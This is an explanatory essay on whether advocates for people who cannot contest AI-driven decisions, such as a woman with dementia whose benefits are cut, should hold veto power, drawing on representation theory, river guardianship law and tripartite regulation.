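# Advocates for People Who Cannot Contest AI Decisions: Whether They Can Be Given Power to Block

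## Who cannot contest a decision, and what power to block means

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a welfare payment, a loan, a job interview or a visit from an inspector. A person who loses by such a decision can usually complain, appeal or sue, but some people cannot. Someone with advanced dementia cannot follow an appeal form, a farmer abroad may find no court that will hear her, and someone who will be born in 2080 cannot object today. An advocate is any person or body that speaks for an affected party in a decision, whatever its powers. Parents, charities, ombudsmen and court-appointed guardians have long done this work in other fields. Whether an advocate can block an AI system's decision or only comment on it depends on why the person cannot object and what the law lets the advocate do.

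### Why people cannot object

Ignorance is probably the most common obstacle to contesting a decision. A flat-hunter whom a screening model ranked last hears only that the flat went to somebody else. Things are worse for an affected third party, meaning someone affected by a system's action who is not its developer (the firm that built it), its deployer (the organisation that uses it) or its user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a booking system that cancels another passenger's travel. In cases like this, the operator may have a complete technical record while the affected person has no notice, no reference number and no way to get a correction. According to Shi and DiFranzo, such a person may need rather little: the action that involved her, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and somewhere to send a correction. Most of this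 is information, and none of it requires someone to speak for her.

Information alone is often not enough to contest a decision. A common way to explain an algorithmic decision is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different to change the result ("with £2,000 more income you would have got the loan"). *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites Grote and Paulo's argument that reading algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which laypeople cannot be assumed to have. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI, quotes an interviewee who said that people cannot exercise the right to contest "properly without assistance". They need a lawyer, or a caseworker who understands models. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) puts legal representatives in a separate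 group from the "decision subjects" they may act for. The separation matters because a client ordinarily chooses her lawyer, instructs him and can dismiss him.

Young children and people with severe dementia can make little use of a letter or a lawyer. They lack legal capacity, which is the law's recognition that a person can make binding decisions and bring proceedings for herself, so a lawyer has no one to take instructions from. The traditional remedy is to have someone else act for them. A guardian is an advocate with legal authority to decide or sue in the represented party's place, often across a whole area of life such as money or medical care. A next friend is someone a court allows to bring a single case for a person who cannot bring it, as when a parent sues over a child's injury. Capacity comes in degrees, and many people with early dementia can say clearly that they want their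 money back but cannot manage the paperwork. They don't need a guardian, and a helper may be enough.

Some people cannot contest a decision because they are far from those who made it. *Accountability as Resistance*, by the political theorist Suzanne Dovi, describes Bill Clinton's apology to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee for championing food aid and low tariffs on American rice, which wrecked Haiti's own rice production. Dovi points out that plenty of accountability mechanisms governed that aid, but they gave priority to American interests, and agribusiness, shipping companies and some charities kept pressing Congress to continue it. Haitian farmers were competent adults with a good deal to say, but they had very little influence over the officials who made the decision. People in that position need a forum, which might be a foreign court or regulator that will take their complaint,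 or a local body that brings it on their instructions. Because they can give instructions, an advocate has little excuse for acting on their behalf without asking them.

People who know about an AI decision and are competent to contest it may still not sue, because each of them has lost too little. If a pricing model overcharges two million customers by £3 each, no customer will go to court over £3, and the firm keeps £6 million. Keller and Drake, in Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022), expect courts to struggle with AI decisions that do large harm to a society but limited, varied harm to each person in it. The usual answer is to pool the claims, and *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends class actions and joint advocacy for this reason. The lawyer then acts for many people who never chose him. Keller and Drake report the standard complaint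 that the organisations behind these suits appointed themselves and often work with law firms that profit from the result, though a customer who dislikes the suit can at least say so.

Future people and non-human parties cannot be asked what they want. People not yet born have no wishes to consult, and a decision may be decades old by the time they can object to it, so only a standing office or a rule written in advance can protect their interests. Animals have interests that a vet can observe, but a river has no wishes, so its advocate defends a standard that people set, such as a level of water quality. A legislature or court must first decide whether the river counts as a party.

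A rough test is whether the affected party could contest the decision if somebody told her about it in time and paid for a good lawyer. If she could, she needs information and a lawyer. Appointing a surrogate would take away her choice about whether to contest, and she may have good reasons to let the matter drop. The flat-hunter and the airline passenger pass this test easily. The overcharged customers also pass, although running two million separate cases would be impractical, and so do the Haitian farmers if a court will hear them. The four-year-old, the person with severe dementia, the unborn and the river do not. The test works less well when a system acts within seconds, because even a competent adult hears about the decision too late and has to depend on somebody else watching on her behalf.

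### What a surrogate lacks

The idea of a representative whom the represented did not choose comes from the study of legislatures. In *Rethinking Representation*, Jane Mansbridge (2003) identified surrogate representation, in which a legislator represents constituents outside her own district, as one of several ways American legislators represent people. Lavi, in *Surrogate representation in a comparative perspective*, quotes the core of her definition, "a representative with whom one has no electoral relationship", and explains that Mansbridge thought it compensated voters whose candidate lost at home or whose preferred policies attract only a minority there. Applied beyond legislatures, surrogate representation means acting for people who did not choose their representative and cannot dismiss them.

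Mansbridge's concept of a surrogate fits imperfectly here, because the voters it describes also have their own legislator and can vote in the next election. A surrogate adds to the representation they already have, whereas a man with dementia whose guardian does nothing may have no one else to represent him.

Jennifer Rubenstein's *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007) starts from weakness rather than geography. On what she calls the standard model, holding an actor accountable means sanctioning it when it fails in its obligations without a justification or excuse. Weak parties cannot sanction strong ones, so on that model they cannot hold them accountable. Dovi quotes her list of the causes, which includes poverty, ill-health, illiteracy, exclusion and the danger of organising. Rubenstein's second-best is surrogate accountability, in which a third party sanctions the powerful on behalf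 of those who cannot. She judges that it delivers only some of the benefits of standard accountability and is usually inferior to it. Dovi notes that sanctions also come after the fact. A fine may deter the next bad decision, but it does not stop the one that has already taken someone's home.

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) divides the formal side of representation into two parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* entry. Authorisation is the means by which a representative obtains the position. Accountability is the ability of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or the representative's responsiveness to them. An election supplies both, because the same voters choose a representative and can remove her. A surrogate gets neither from the people she acts for. A guardian's authority comes from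 a court and a commissioner's from a statute. A campaign group has the kind of authority that, as *Self-Authorized Representatives* describes it, no one formally grants or can formally revoke.

Other people can provide some of the accountability that the represented cannot. A judge can remove a bad guardian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge later distinguished accountability as punishment from accountability as "giving an account", and a surrogate can at least explain herself to a court or the public. But she then answers to them rather than to the people she represents. Pitkin also required that the wishes of the represented be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and it is hard to see how the wishes of people in 2080 meet that condition. In her view, an advocate for them may be doing something useful that is not quite representation.

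The gap does harm when the surrogate and the represented disagree. In Rubenstein's hardest example, which Dovi discusses at length, aid workers in West Africa demanded sex from refugees in exchange for food. Some of the women did not want the aid organisations to punish the workers. One said that if she named the man he would lose his job, and asked how she would then feed her child and herself. An organisation that sacks him enforces a standard, but Rubenstein doubts that this counts as accountability *to the woman*, because she rejects the standard. Dovi thinks the argument about punishment excuses the organisation too easily, since it could have given the women better options than the two they had. She also wants people who depend on surrogates to have a choice of surrogate.

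That seems right for refugees, but it does not help people who cannot choose. A more modest arrangement, which *Guarding the guards* calls "pluralist accountability", may suit them better. Third parties set human-rights standards for international organisations, review their conduct and impose sanctions, so nobody has to pretend that the standards came from the victims.

### Six powers in one benefits office

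In an invented example, a benefits office posts every claimant a review letter once a year. If a claimant doesn't reply within 21 days, a model estimates from their file whether they are still eligible. If the score is below a certain level, the software closes the case and the payments stop. In one month it closes 1,000 cases. Most of these people moved house, went into hospital or left the envelope unopened, but 80 have dementia. One of them, Ruth, is 81, lives alone and keeps her post unread in a drawer. A local dementia charity wants to act for her.

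The least the office can grant the charity is consultation, a chance to speak to a decision-maker who stays free to proceed. The office invites the charity to a meeting and takes notes while the charity explains that people with dementia do not answer letters, but Ruth's case stays closed. The office also chooses whom to consult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Wendy Salkin on informal representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected or formally selected them. An audience can confer that status by inviting someone to stand in for the group, so if the office finds this charity tiresome, it can invite a friendlier one.

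Access to the evidence is worth more than an explanation. Ruth could be told, correctly, that her case was closed because she did not reply and would still be open if she had, but this counterfactual explanation is useless to her. The charity wants the number of closures by age and diagnosis, the score below which the software acts, and the doctor's note that has been in Ruth's file for two years. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that explanation is not enough for contesting a decision and that people need "evidentiary rights" to complement structural reform, not replace it.

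Suppose the charity learns from the figures that the office closes the cases of people with dementia at four times the rate of everyone else. The charity cannot make anyone act on this, but it may not have to. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) points out that the party entitled to information need not be the party entitled to impose sanctions, so the charity could find the fault and leave a court or a minister to deal with it.

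With a right to a reasoned reply, the charity can make the office put its position in writing. The office has to address the four-to-one figure by a set date, and a generic acknowledgement is not enough. It might reply that telephoning every silent claimant would cost more than the closures save. That reason may be lawful, and a judge or a journalist can now test it, but the reply does not get Ruth any money.

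Up to this point, the office has the last word. An advocate with standing, the legal right to start a proceeding that a court or regulator must decide, can get a ruling from outside the office. Legal systems differ on who has standing. A next friend might bring Ruth's own appeal, but whether the charity can challenge the closure rule on behalf of all 80 is a harder question. The ruling may also come too late. If the tribunal takes five months, Ruth goes without payments for that time, and if she is evicted in the third month, winning the appeal will not undo the eviction.

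The rule of suspensive effect deals with that problem by barring anyone from carrying out a challenged decision until the court or regulator has ruled on the challenge. Where the rule does not apply automatically, the advocate has to ask a judge for a temporary order. While the decision is suspended, Ruth's payments continue and the office bears the cost of delay instead of her, which gives it a reason to settle quickly. But some of the 1,000 are ineligible, and if a challenge suspends every closure, the office pays them for five months too and may never get the money back.

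A veto is the power to prevent a decision by refusing consent. If the charity had a veto, the office could not close the case of anyone with a dementia diagnosis unless the charity signed. The charity could block a closure without waiting for a tribunal, but nobody would check its decisions. An advocate with standing can only make somebody else decide, whereas an advocate with a veto decides. If the charity signed a stack of closures without reading them, Ruth would have no way to overrule it.

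Power to block means a veto, or standing combined with either suspensive effect or a realistic chance of a court order to stop. Rights to a hearing, the evidence and a reasoned reply fall short of it. Standing alone is harder to classify, because its value depends on how fast the tribunal acts and what it is willing to order. The powers are ordered by how much they constrain the office, but an advocate can have a strong one without the weaker ones. A charity with a veto but no right to see the files would have to consent or refuse without knowing what was in them, which is arguably worse for Ruth than having a good lawyer with the evidence and a quick tribunal. For most of the other 920 people, a text message and a second letter would do more good than any of these powers.

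### What the block stops

An advocate who wins for Ruth has stopped one decision. Courts know how to do this and it puts little burden on the office, but the model keeps running, so next month the software closes another batch of cases. Individual challenges help least when the policy itself is at fault. A participant in *Two Means to an End Goal* described a system as "badly designed on purpose", and the study concludes that individual explanation and challenge cannot empower citizens when a system is built on the wrong values. Another interviewee preferred to contest patterns of decisions through class actions, which seemed underexplored in EU law.

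Stopping the deployment goes further. If the office has to switch the model off until it can recognise a dementia diagnosis, the block protects people whom no advocate has found, including those who would never have learned why their money stopped. It also affects people who benefited from the system, such as claimants whose renewals it approved within the hour, whom the charity does not represent. The order binds the deployer, but unless it also binds the developer, another county can use the same model.

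Now suppose the office replaces its software with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. In under a minute, the agent closes Ruth's case, tells her landlord that housing support has ended and cancels her free prescriptions. A tribunal is far too slow to block actions already under way. A checkpoint could stop the agent, because it is a point in the software where the agent has to wait for a person or a rule. Shi and DiFranzo insist that the checkpoint must come before the payment is made, the message is sent or the record is changed.

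Shi and DiFranzo also checked how often such controls appear in public documents about AI agents. They audited 63 documents, of which 46 were research papers and the other 17 were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty documents clearly showed how an agent uses tools, and 37 clearly showed monitoring records. Only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints are placed, 2 how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 a way for users or affected people to challenge the action. The audit covers only public documents, and firms may have controls they do not describe. But Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with a lot of technical detail, which should have made such controls easier to find, so 1 in 63 is low. Suspensive effect does not help Ruth if the agent finishes before anyone can file. An advocate can block an agent's action only if somebody has built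 in a pause beforehand, and if the advocate, or a rule she can enforce, helps determine what happens during it.

Some argue that people who cannot object for themselves need a guardian who can stop a decision. Others would give the advocate the evidence and standing to force a review, but leave the final decision to a judge or regulator. Defenders of consultation reply that no advocate should have the power to block decisions on behalf of people who can neither choose nor dismiss that advocate.

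## The case for guardians who can stop a decision

If Ruth still qualifies for her benefit, she has a legal right to it, and a tribunal would correct the office's mistake if she appealed. But she will never open the letter. People who want guardians with the power to block decisions start from cases like hers. They argue that a right is worthless to someone who cannot invoke it if nobody else can invoke it for them. They also predict that an office free to ignore the charity will probably listen to easy requests, such as larger print on the envelope, but stop listening when the charity asks it to keep paying 80 people. The charity would then have little influence when Ruth most needs its help, while the office could use the minutes of a meeting to show that it had consulted.

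The office has little to lose by ignoring Ruth, because she is unlikely to complain or ring a journalist, whereas paying her costs money every month. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on officials being wicked. Some would do the right thing anyway, but supporters of guardianship think she should not have to rely on that.

### Stone's guardian for a river

The classic version of the argument is about nature. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the American law professor Stone (1972) proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans and rivers. He first argued that something has a legal right only if some public body is willing to review actions that appear to violate that right. If a university expels a student and no judge or official will ask for its reasons, the student has no legal right to his education.

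Stone argued that review alone is not enough to give something a legal right, because the law can protect a thing purely for somebody else's benefit. He added three conditions: the holder must be able to start legal proceedings, the court must take injury to the holder into account, and the remedy must benefit the holder. He compared two societies that allow slavery. In one, a master can sue a stranger who beats his slave and collect the slave's lost market value. In the other, the slave can sue for his own pain and keep the money. Both societies discourage beatings, but the slave has a right only in the second.

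A polluted stream failed all three conditions under the common law. Only someone whose own rights the pollution had violated, usually a landowner downstream, could sue. If 100 owners each lost $100 a year, perhaps none would bother. Others polluted the stream themselves or depended on the polluter for a living. Stone cited an 1895 case in which a California court refused the attorney general's request to stop a lumber mill's pollution because the owners downstream had not complained. Most of them relied on the mill's business. When an owner did sue, the court weighed the owner's economic losses against the polluter's and did not count the harm to fish. Any damages went to the owner. If a factory did $10,000 of harm to the stream each year but only $3,000 to the owners who sued, it might pay the $3,000 and keep polluting. Owners who won a court order could also "sell out" the stream by taking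 money not to enforce it.

Stone proposed copying what courts already did for people who had become senile and for bankrupt companies. A "friend" of the river, such as an environmental charity, would ask a court to create a guardianship and could become the guardian. The guardian could inspect the river, monitor what factories put into it, speak at hearings on water standards and sue in the river's name.

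American courts were then trying a simpler approach, letting more environmental groups sue in their own names. Stone thought a guardian would do better because it would follow the river for years instead of turning up for one case. A defeat would also bind the river, so the same campaigners could not sue again under a new name. The courts' approach soon met a setback when the Sierra Club challenged a planned resort in California's Mineral King Valley. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the club lacked standing, and Justice Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley itself should have standing.

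Stone expected critics to say that nobody can know what a river needs. He replied that he could tell from dry blades and yellow patches that his lawn wanted water, and with more certainty than the Attorney General could tell whether "the United States" wanted to appeal a case. The reply works well for lawns, but Stone conceded in a footnote that it weakens as the ward grows, since it is harder to say what a mountain or a planet wants than what a stand of smog-damaged pines wants. It also weakens when a ward's wants conflict. Ruth wants her money, but she may also want officials to leave her alone. How accurately a surrogate can judge between such wants is an empirical question.

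A second objection was that government departments already looked after public land. Stone answered that the Department of the Interior served many interests at once. He added that he had no reason to doubt that officials ran Social Security for his benefit, but he still would not give up his right to challenge what they did to him. Ruth's charity could make the same argument about the benefits office.

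Stone's guardian has no veto, however. It sues, and a court decides. Stone imagined a nuclear plant that would save a million homes $1 a year each but warm the sea enough to kill off a rare species of sea urchin. Preventing the warming would cost as much as the plant saved. He did not conclude that the urchins' guardian should win. He suggested that the operator might establish a new colony elsewhere, and that judges who had to put a figure on the loss should start high and let those representing the human interests argue it down. Courts could also remove a guardian with a conflict of interest. Because a river has no relatives to watch its guardian, Stone suggested that the attorney general supervise the guardian, as with charitable trusts.

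A case that Stone reported as his article went to press shows why the choice of guardian matters. A New York judge had made a law professor the guardian of an unrelated foetus whose mother had arranged an abortion, so that he could bring a class action for all foetuses in the same position in the city's municipal hospitals. He obtained a preliminary order, and appeals were pending. Stone considered this more radical than appointing a guardian for a lake, because the law already recognised the mother as the person to decide. A volunteer who offers to speak for Ruth may likewise push aside a daughter who knows her better.

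### A river with two representatives

New Zealand has had a guardianship of this kind since 2017. Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which settled historical claims by the Māori people of the Whanganui River, made the river a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, which acts in the river's name. The iwi (Māori peoples) with interests in the river nominate one of them, and the environment minister, after consulting colleagues, nominates the other for the Crown. Each side must ask for the other's comments, and then they make both appointments jointly. Scoop's *Appointment Of New Te Pou Tupua Welcomed* lists eight iwi that took part, and the Whanganui Chronicle reported a three-year term. The government has a say in who represents the river against its own decisions, but it cannot fill the office alone.

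The representatives exercise the river's legal rights, manage a fund for its health and take part in official proceedings that are open to them. They also help agree the register of commissioners qualified to hear permit applications about the river, which gives them some influence over who decides those applications. Officials making decisions under a list of other statutes must take the river's status into account and explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. This is close to the right to a reasoned reply that the charity might have in Ruth's case, but here the river's status as a legal person supports the right.

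A company does not need the representatives' consent for a permit to take water from the river, dam it, divert it or discharge into it, although the authority deciding the application may treat them as an affected person. The company may need their consent to use the parts of the riverbed that used to belong to the Crown, because the river now owns them. Even there, existing permits and structures continue, and the Crown or a council can take limited interests in the land for public works. Any veto the representatives have therefore comes from the river's rights as a landowner and has little to do with their role as guardians.

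The New Zealand Parliament also dealt with Stone's worry about selling out the stream. Under the usual planning rules, an authority disregards a proposal's effects on anybody who has consented to it in writing. But it must consider the effects on the Whanganui River even if the river's representatives have signed. A similar rule would help Ruth if the charity got careless, because the office would have to check whether she was eligible even if the charity had signed.

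These arrangements rely on the Resource Management Act 1991, the country's main planning law. *The RMA Is Gone* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Parliament passed two bills to replace it. The representatives' access to a water hearing therefore depends partly on how the new laws treat affected persons. A guardian whose access comes from a statute written for other purposes can lose that access when the statute is reformed for unrelated reasons.

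A river can also get substantial protection without anyone's consent being required. On the Waikato River, iwi relied on a restoration strategy that settlement legislation had made the guiding framework. Farming and industry interests appealed against the regional council's plan to cut pollution, but the Environment Court largely upheld it after almost a decade of hearings and appeals, according to Te Ao Māori News' *River iwi celebrate landmark victory* (2026).

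### Guardians for people affected by AI

Most proposals for AI concern groups of people, who can sometimes speak for themselves. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) start from the harm AI systems do to neighbourhoods and communities as well as individuals. They describe American and European laws that bring affected groups into decisions about AI and data, and want the law to treat these groups as rights-holders, with some form of group right to contest AI systems. A court would have to hear a group with such a right, whereas an office can choose whom it consults. In Ruth's case, the group could challenge the closure rule itself instead of 80 separate closures.

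People with dementia can't elect a spokesman, so the law would have to specify who speaks for them. The spokesman would also need evidence and experts. Kaminski, in *Voices In, Voices Out*, looked at several recent measures and concluded that none adequately provides the transparency and expertise that affected people need for real influence.

The most demanding proposal comes from the human rights lawyer van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*. He complains that organisations can ignore their advisory councils, and that they disband panels of ethicists when the scrutiny becomes inconvenient. He wants the law to create public oversight boards "with veto power over applications". He argues that an audit that finds an algorithm structurally racist should have the legal force to shut it down, and that communities disproportionately harmed by a system should be able to halt it.

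His complaint is plausible, though he names no particular council or panel. He also leaves out two basic details, who would appoint the board and who could overrule its veto. If the minister who bought the software picks the members, the veto will probably go unused. If the members answer to nobody, they could refuse a tool that finds tumours earlier, and the patients it would have helped could not appeal. Medicines regulators have a similar power, but they apply published tests, and companies can challenge their decisions in court.

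Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, prefer a gradual transfer of power. They adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, into four tiers:

- In the consumer-based tier, people use AI services and fill in the occasional survey.
- In the tier that private organisations lead, companies take some feedback but control the model and its training data.
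- In the government-controlled tier, agencies set enforceable rules and hold public consultations.
- In the citizen-controlled tier, citizens' assemblies oversee deployment, and communities own training data through trusts or cooperatives.

Only the steps near the top of this ladder include the power to block. Statutory councils with partial authority over deployments are one step into the third tier. Local AI councils would begin as advisers and might later gain the power to decide. Collective ownership of data resembles ownership of the riverbed because an owner can refuse. Mushkani and colleagues accept that citizen bodies would need experts, especially in fields such as healthcare and aviation. They respond to the objection that these bodies would be parochial by keeping broad state standards in place.

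The nine case studies are encouraging for people who can attend. In one, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers tested it on past data, it gave more priority to organisations serving poorer areas with less access to food. But everyone in that group could come to a workshop, which Ruth could not do, and an assembly of her neighbours might choose to close the cases of people who don't respond and spend the savings on the swimming pool.

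The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that courts should generally defer to legislatures but step in when the political process shuts a group out or when a majority's representatives systematically disregard that group's interests. Judges then provide "virtual representation" by considering how a law affects people whom the legislators did not properly represent. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to algorithmic discrimination. A model that has learned from unrepresentative data, or from an employer's history of promoting men, can carry the majority's advantages into new decisions. She proposes a firm separation between the AI system and whoever reviews it. Where a lawsuit is too difficult, an independent body that works much like a court would review the system.

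Katyal's virtual representative is a reviewer, so it never has to guess what Ruth would have wanted. But like a court, it cannot go looking for cases. Katyal's main success story is from Houston, where teachers challenged a secret algorithm that rated their performance and had led to twelve dismissals. The judge wrote that "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". Katyal says the injustice would never have come to light if the teachers had not been able to sue. They knew they had lost their jobs, but Ruth doesn't know her case is closed, so someone else would have to bring it to the reviewer.

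Her example of separation, which comes from European data protection law, is also weak. She likens the "controller", which must assess the risks of certain data processing, to a judge, but the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In Ruth's case, the benefits office would be assessing itself.

| Proposal | Who appoints the advocate | What it can stop | Who can overrule it |
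|---|---|---|---|
| Stone's guardian | A court, after a "friend" applies | Harm to the river, if a court agrees | The court, which can also remove it |
| The Whanganui River's representatives | The iwi and the Crown, jointly | Some uses of the riverbed, but no use of the water | The permit authority on water; the Crown or a council taking land for public works |
| Kaminski and Malgieri's group right | The group, or whoever the law allows to act for it | An AI system, if the challenge succeeds | The court or regulator that hears the challenge |
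| Van Geuns's oversight board | Unspecified | Any application within its remit | Unspecified |
| Mushkani and colleagues' citizen control | The community, through assemblies and trusts | Deployments and uses of data that it governs | Unspecified, though broad state standards remain |
| Katyal's reviewer | The state, as with judges | A policy of using a discriminatory or unexplained algorithm | A higher court, where the reviewer is a court |

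### From "cannot contest" to a veto

Only the oversight board has a general veto. Most of the others depend on a court or regulator, with good reason. Ruth cannot contest the closure, so somebody must be able to contest it for her. But even at her sharpest, she could only have appealed, and a tribunal would have decided. Taking her place therefore only justifies giving the surrogate the same right to appeal.

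The office cannot lawfully ignore a tribunal's order, so the fear that it will ignore the charity doesn't justify a veto either. The danger that Ruth loses her home before the ruling is a reason for suspending the decision until the tribunal rules. To justify a veto, its supporters must also show that standing with suspension would not be enough.

A veto can protect people even when their guardian does nothing. If an office needs a charity's consent to close someone's case, the case stays open until somebody signs, whereas under a right of appeal it closes unless somebody files. This is a big advantage for people nobody is checking on. A veto is also cheap to use. A small charity can refuse 80 closures in an afternoon, but it may not be able to afford 80 appeals.

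The law can provide both advantages without giving the charity the final say. It could require the office to notify the charity 14 days before closing a case. If the charity objected, the case would stay open unless the office persuaded a tribunal to close it. The office would have to bring the proceedings and prove that the case should be closed, much as Stone wanted those representing human interests to have to argue for lowering a high estimate of the damage.

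A harder objection to answer is that the tribunal itself is the problem. The courts in Stone's examples were willing to hear a landowner but still gave the fish no weight. A guardian in front of such a court would lose every time, and suspension would only delay the loss. A veto would overcome this problem, but so would a law requiring the court to count the injury, and that law would also bind the guardian.

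A guardian's veto seems best justified where the represented person would have had one. Suppose Ruth's care home wants an AI system to imitate her dead husband's voice because it calms her in the evenings. When she was well, she could have refused without giving a reason, and no tribunal would have weighed her refusal against the home's staffing needs. Whoever now decides for her should be able to refuse too. The same reasoning covers medical treatment and property, including a riverbed, but it doesn't cover a benefits decision, which was never Ruth's to make. It gives no clear answer for people born in 2080, because they have never held a power that a guardian could take over.

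## The case for advocates who oppose but cannot veto

On a second view, the dementia charity should get only Ruth's right to contest the benefits decision, because the decision was never hers to make. The charity would become a full party to the case, with access to the office's files, money for lawyers and experts, and a right to appeal if it loses. A tribunal with no stake in the office's budget would decide the case.

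Bad advocates can do less harm under this arrangement than they could with a veto. If the charity misjudges what Ruth needs, or objects to every closure to please its donors, it still has to persuade a judge who has also heard from the office. Because the judge hears both sides, the charity can argue only one and leave the office's lawyer to raise the cost of telephoning silent claimants. If the charity had a veto, it would have to weigh that cost against Ruth's rent itself.

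Whoever rules on the advocate's objections must be neutral, though. Regulators enforce many rules for companies without a judge ever being involved, and they can become sympathetic to the companies they deal with.

### A third seat in the negotiations

In *Tripartism* (1991) and the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite looked for a way to prevent capture, the process by which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. But they thought the usual remedies destroyed something useful.

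They borrowed an example from John Scholz about a firm that has to cut its sulphur emissions. If the firm and the regulator trust each other, the firm can try a cleverer technique than the one in the rulebook and remove 100 tons a year for $2 million. Without trust, the firm follows the letter of the rules and removes 75 tons for $3 million. But a firm that cheats a trusting regulator spends only $1 million and removes 50 tons.

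An inspector who visits the same firm year after year builds trust with it but also learns to overlook problems. Rotating inspectors makes both capture and cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred to keep the same inspector and bring in a third party.

Under an arrangement called tripartism, a public-interest group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

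Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is workplace safety. The workers elect a representative, who walks round with the government inspector, asks questions at the meeting afterwards and receives a copy of the report. If the inspector ignores a dangerous machine, the representative can take enforcement action herself. Ayres and Braithwaite report that most Australian states had recently reformed their laws along these lines, and that Victoria had 14,000 safety representatives and 200 government inspectors.

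The group can be self-interested. If a regulator lets wheat producers keep prices up, the best opponent may be the flour millers, who know the market and don't want to pay those prices. The group can also make extreme demands. A regulator who asks for what the law requires, and bargains with a firm that wants to do less, will probably settle for less than the law requires. A group that asks for more than the law requires raises the settlement. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, the group would make matters worse only if it had as much bargaining power as the firm and its demands were more than twice as far above the legal requirement as the firm's were below it, which they considered highly implausible.

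Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite expected groups to settle most disputes through negotiation, since going to court is expensive. But they thought nobody would take a group seriously in negotiations unless it could sue. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite's earlier study of 96 Australian regulators offers some support for this. It found a cluster of agencies that had enormous powers, such as stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them and relied on talking instead. The study couldn't show that these agencies got better results.

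### What capture costs a firm

A firm can escape punishment by winning a regulator over only partly. Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured regulator as one that gives some weight to the firm's interests and the rest to the public's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting a cheating firm off is worth 4 to the firm and 0 to the public, while punishing it is worth 1 to each. A regulator that gives the firm a weight of *w* and the public 1 − *w* values leniency at 4*w* and punishment at 1. It therefore lets the firm off once *w* is above a quarter, even if it still gives the public almost three-quarters of the weight.

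To see what an opponent adds, suppose the benefits office pays a firm to close cases. A rule says the firm must telephone any silent claimant with a dementia diagnosis before closing the case, and a regulator enforces the rule. Using invented numbers again, suppose ignoring the rule saves the firm 5, and getting the regulator to overlook this costs it 3 in lobbying, lunches and a job for a retired inspector. The firm therefore gains 5 − 3 = 2 by capturing the regulator.

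Now suppose the charity has the regulator's information and the right to sue. It sues with probability 0.6, and when it does, the court imposes a penalty of 10. The expected penalty is 6, so the firm's expected result is 5 − 3 − 6 = −4, and the firm would do better to make the phone calls.

The firm could try to win over the charity as well. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, any uncaptured group can bring a case, so the firm has to win over the regulator and every group with the right to sue. If winning over the charity also costs 3, the firm loses 1.

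| What happens | Calculation | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm obeys the rule | No saving and no cost | 0 |
| It captures the regulator, and nobody else can sue | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| It captures the regulator, and the charity sues with probability 0.6 | 5 − 3 − (0.6 × 10) | −4 |
| It captures the regulator, and the charity sues with probability 0.1 | 5 − 3 − (0.1 × 10) | 1 |
| It captures the regulator and a charity that costs 3 | 5 − 3 − 3 | −1 |
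| It captures the regulator and a charity that costs 1 | 5 − 3 − 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, capture becomes worthwhile again once the chance of a penalty falls below 0.2, so a charity that can rarely afford to sue is not much of a threat. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this, and wanted the state to give weaker groups money to hire technical experts, as well as rights. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, suggested fees for successful private prosecutions where the state lacks capacity. Fees would attract lawyers to cases with large penalties, but might not attract any to Ruth's.

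The last row of the table is awkward for tripartism. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that firms can win over some groups more easily than others, but they have the incorruptible ones in mind. They doubt that any company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. But a local charity that gets half its income from the firm's foundation may be easy to win over, and may even side with the firm without being asked.

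### Captured groups and zealous ones

Ayres and Braithwaite worried even more about groups that fight too much. An environmental group that settles with a factory may lose donations. A union leader can win more votes by losing a glorious fight than by reaching a dull settlement that makes the factory safer. Such groups might take a firm to court over a technicality after it had, in good faith, found a better way to cut pollution.

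They answered that excluded groups have good reasons to behave like this. A group with no influence can offer its members only symbolic victories. If it can't see the regulator's files, it can't tell the cheats from the honest firms, so it attacks both. If it is given the files and a seat, they argued, it will start to care about results. If it remains a zealot, it has to convince a judge while the firm and the regulator both give evidence against it.

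Ayres and Braithwaite had only thin evidence. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and poor enforcement could itself cause complaints. In another American study, Rees found that joint safety committees of managers and workers settled most problems quickly, but in serious disputes managers sometimes announced what the rules required and the workers gave way. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded from this and similar research that weakness, disorganisation and apathy were bigger problems than zealotry.

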